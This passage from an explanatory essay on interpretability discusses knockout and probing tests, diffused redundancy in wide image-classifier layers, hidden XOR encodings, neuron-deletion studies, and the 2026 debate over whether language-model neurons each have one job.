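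The predictor's success doesn't show that the network uses the XOR either. Marks counted an XOR as linearly represented if a probe could classify it, but noted that the term normally requires the network to use the direction too. Interference would produce a readable direction even if no later layer depended on it. Testing whether the network uses the direction would require editing the activations along it, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

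An easier check is to train the same linear predictor on XORs that are of no use to the network, such as speaker XOR negation. This is a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task. If the predictor does as well on those XORs as on the factor that the tester tried to remove, it may be succeeding only because a wide layer makes many combinations readable.

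## Wide layers, where removing one unit changes little

Mahon and colleagues designed the knockout test for autoencoders with a short list of units. The layers of ordinary image classifiers have hundreds or thousands, and new predictors can do without most of them. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how many. (This is Vedant Nanda, not the Neel Nanda who probed Othello-GPT.)

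They took networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and recorded the last layer before the output, which has 2,048 units in a standard ResNet50. They trained a linear probe for a new task on a random subset of the units and compared its accuracy with that of a probe on the whole layer, using five random subsets of each size. The tasks were CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which have 10 and 100 classes of small pictures, and two sets of photographs, one of 102 kinds of flower and the other of 37 breeds of pet.

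With a random 20% of ResNet50's units, the CIFAR10 probe came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy. To compare networks, Vedant Nanda and colleagues define diffused redundancy as

DR = 1 − f / n,

where n is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of random units that reaches, on average, a chosen share of the full accuracy. The table uses a share of 90%. The last column converts the CIFAR10 score into a number of units.

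| Network | Units | DR, CIFAR10 | DR, CIFAR100 | DR, flowers | DR, pets | Units needed for CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 115 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 102 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 205 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 102 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 205 |

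The layer widths differ by a factor of ten, but CIFAR10 needs between 100 and 205 units in every network. These counts are rough because the experiment tried only a few subset sizes. Classifying flowers is harder, and ResNet50 needs about 1,640 of its units to do it.

Training, as well as width, affects how many units a network can lose. A ResNet50 trained on pictures altered to make it err (adversarial training) could lose far more units than an ordinary ResNet50 before its accuracy fell by the same share. A random 10% of its units arranged the pictures in nearly the same way as the whole layer, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

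When Vedant Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with narrower final layers, the redundancy decreased. With eight units, the probe needed about 90% of them. Two training methods that discourage units from depending on one another made almost no difference, and Nanda and colleagues conjecture that redundancy arises naturally in wide layers.

Average accuracy can hide part of the effect of removing units. As the number of units fell, most of the lost accuracy came from a few classes, so a tester who removes many units should check accuracy separately for each value of a factor.

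All these probes are linear, so the surviving information they read is not encoded as XORs. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a theoretical reason to expect this in wide layers. They prove that if a classifier has at least as many units as there are independent directions in the factors that determine its labels, then under the best possible training, the part of the layer that the classifier reads is a linear mixture of those factors. With fewer units, the best encoding is generally nonlinear. Their proof that each unit encodes one factor needs further conditions, including no negative activations, a preference for small activations, and exactly as many units as factors, which rules out layers with spare units.

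### Removing one unit, then hundreds

A made-up layer of 1,000 units shows why the one-unit test stops being useful. Suppose a factor is +1 or −1 equally often, and the layer encodes it in one of two ways.

- In the compact code, 20 units each contain the factor plus random noise with standard deviation 1. They encode nothing else, and the other 980 units contain no information about the factor.
- In the spread code, all 1,000 units contain the factor, but with noise of standard deviation 7.07.

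If the noise is independent between units, the best predictor averages the m informative units that remain. With noise of standard deviation σ, its accuracy is

Φ(√m / σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. For both complete codes, √m / σ is 4.47 and accuracy is almost 100%.

The compact code is disentangled in the weaker sense because the factor has its own group of units. The spread code isn't if its units also carry other factors. But removing one unit from either code lowers accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so both get a knockout score of zero. The single-unit score is 0.68 for the compact code and 0.11 for the spread one, so it does distinguish them.

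To see the difference in a knockout test, the tester can remove more and more units, retrain each time, and plot accuracy against the number removed. These are points on the curves, in percent:

| Units removed | Compact, most correlated first | Compact, random order | Spread, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 19 | 84.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
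| 20 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 500 | 50.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 900 | 50.0 | 86.4 | 92.1 |

Removing the most correlated units first clearly separates the two codes. Accuracy on the compact code falls to chance after 20 removals, while accuracy on the spread code barely changes until most of the layer is gone. Random removal hardly distinguishes them, because a random half of the layer still contains about 10 of the 20 good units.

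The variation in accuracy between random subsets is more informative. Removing 900 units at random removes all 20 of the compact code's good units about 12% of the time, and accuracy then falls to 50%. The spread code gets 92.1% whichever units remain. Vedant Nanda and colleagues found little variation between their five subsets and take this as evidence that the redundancy is spread through the layer. The inference is sound if the subsets are small enough, since with half the units left, accuracy would be equally steady for both codes.

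### Where an XOR pair hides

Suppose two of the compact code's 980 uninformative units hold an XOR encoding of the factor, like the pair in the hidden XOR code. Neither unit correlates with the factor, so both rank among the noise units.

After the tester removes the 20 good units, an MLP can still predict the factor perfectly from the pair. The other 980 units all tie at zero, so the tester removes them in random order, taking out another 327 on average before breaking up the pair. A linear predictor would be at chance after the first 20 removals, which would wrongly suggest that only those units encoded the factor. The gap between the two curves shows that there is a nonlinear source, but not which units it is in.

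Random removal is worse at finding the pair because it soon removes at least one of the two units. Removing half the layer leaves both units in place only 25% of the time, and removing 900 units does so only 1% of the time.

To locate the pair, the tester could try every combination of two units. Ten units have 45 pairs. A layer of 4,096 units, like VGG16's, has

4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560

pairs. If training an MLP on one pair takes a second, the search takes 97 days. If the encoding needs three units, there are 11.4 billion combinations, and the search takes about 360 years.

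A shortcut can find exact XORs of two units without any training. If bits are written as +1 and −1, the XOR of two bits is their product, apart from its sign, so a single matrix multiplication gives the correlation between the factor and the product of every pair. But among 8.4 million pairs unrelated to the factor, the best would reach a correlation of about 0.05 by chance in a sample of 10,000 pictures. A faint XOR could be lost among these chance correlations, though an exact one would stand out easily. The shortcut would also miss combinations of two units whose product doesn't correlate with the factor.

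### Available information and used information

A knockout test measures what information is available in the remaining units. Researchers also use "ablation" for a second experiment, which shows what a working network uses. They delete units inside the network, leave its weights unchanged and measure the damage to its output. The interpretability researcher David Bau, in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, reduces much of the field to these two questions: "what does it know, and what does it use?"

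Knockout and probe results can differ in either direction. A network may depend on a unit whose information is also available elsewhere, and it may not use a unit from which a probe can read a factor perfectly.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) is an early DeepMind example of the second experiment. It describes deleting units from image classifiers, one at a time and in growing groups. Some units were selective, such as "cat neurons" that respond only to pictures of cats. Other units were confusing because they responded to a seemingly random mixture of pictures. On the whole, deleting the selective units did no more damage than deleting the confusing ones.

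They also compared networks that had learned to classify new pictures with networks that had only memorised their training pictures. The networks that generalised relied less on any single unit and could lose more units before failing. This is another reason not to treat a low knockout score as a fault in itself.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, looked more closely at the weak link between selectivity and damage. In each layer of four image classifiers, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a class and how active they were on average. They trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class, then set the group to zero in the network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

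Probes worked best on the most selective groups of units, including units that responded much less to the class than to other pictures. Deleting these less responsive units had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Deleting units that were both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, deleting that group lowered the rank of the correct answer for pictures of bookcases by nearly 300 places.

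Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier work found little effect of selectivity because it averaged over active and inactive units. That is plausible, but the method could also exaggerate the importance of active units. Setting a unit to zero changes the layer more if the unit is usually far from zero, so part of the damage may come from the size of the disturbance rather than the loss of class information. Replacing each unit's activation with its average value would be a fairer comparison.

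### Does each neuron in a language model have one job?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that individual neurons in language models are much easier to understand than the field had believed. By neurons they meant the hidden units of the MLP in each transformer layer, not the 5,120 numbers that Marks probed in LLaMA, which hold the running total of all the layers' contributions.

The argument began in October with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

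These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron in an early image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes, which both share. The essay also describes a language neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts such offshoots as part of one job, and acknowledges that the total changes with the threshold for weak activations.

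The change is easier to judge in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Because the model is the same, the increase comes from better tools and a different standard, in unknown proportions. The blogger thezvi also warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

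Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Nanda's view that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Later experiments depend less on judgement about what belongs together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model each time it processed text. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. The deleted neurons differ from one word to the next, so the model could not necessarily do without 92.2% of its neurons altogether. They also found that most neurons have one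 role or one dominant role, though some have several unrelated ones.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still be involved in unrelated facts on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name John both when the text should name the fourth Gospel's author and when it should name John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In each case, the neuron adds only the name.

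Earlier work also supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

I find it convincing that a neuron in a large language model usually does something a short description can capture when it fires strongly, which is the moderate version of the claim. The 90% figure is much less certain.

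### One job per neuron, many neurons per factor

These findings are consistent with a knockout score near zero. The score depends on how many neurons encode a factor, and many neurons can encode the same factor even if each has only one job. In DCI's terms, D can be high while C is low, a combination Mueller and colleagues found in the features of sparse autoencoders.

Cammarata describes how a small network may have one neuron for cars, while a larger one may have separate neurons for many specific cars. Suppose half the pictures in a set show cars, split equally among 50 car models, and each car model has a neuron that responds only to it. If the factor is "car or not", removing one neuron makes a predictor miss one car in 50. Accuracy falls from 100% to 99%, which is a knockout score of 0.02 after correcting for chance.

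If the factor is instead whether the picture shows that particular model of car, the new predictor can only output "no" once that model's neuron is removed. The knockout score is then 1, if this constant output counts as chance. The same clean neuron therefore scores 0.02 or 1, depending on how broad a factor the tester has chosen.

Facts in language models seem to resemble the broad factor. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar pattern for predictions in general. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each word or word fragment so that loss rose by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in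 the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

The choice of units also affects the score. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total. A neuron with one function can therefore change thousands of the units that Marks probed. Removing one of those units would barely reduce a new predictor's accuracy, even if a single neuron had supplied all the information.

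These deletion experiments on language models measure what a working model uses, not what a new predictor could recover from the remaining neurons. They also don't rule out an XOR. If one neuron encoded who owns an Othello disc and another encoded whose turn it is, each would have a clear meaning on its own, but the disc's colour could be read only from the two together. Neel Nanda raises a similar worry in the Hindustan Times, that a neuron with an innocent description could be part of something dangerous when it fires together with another.
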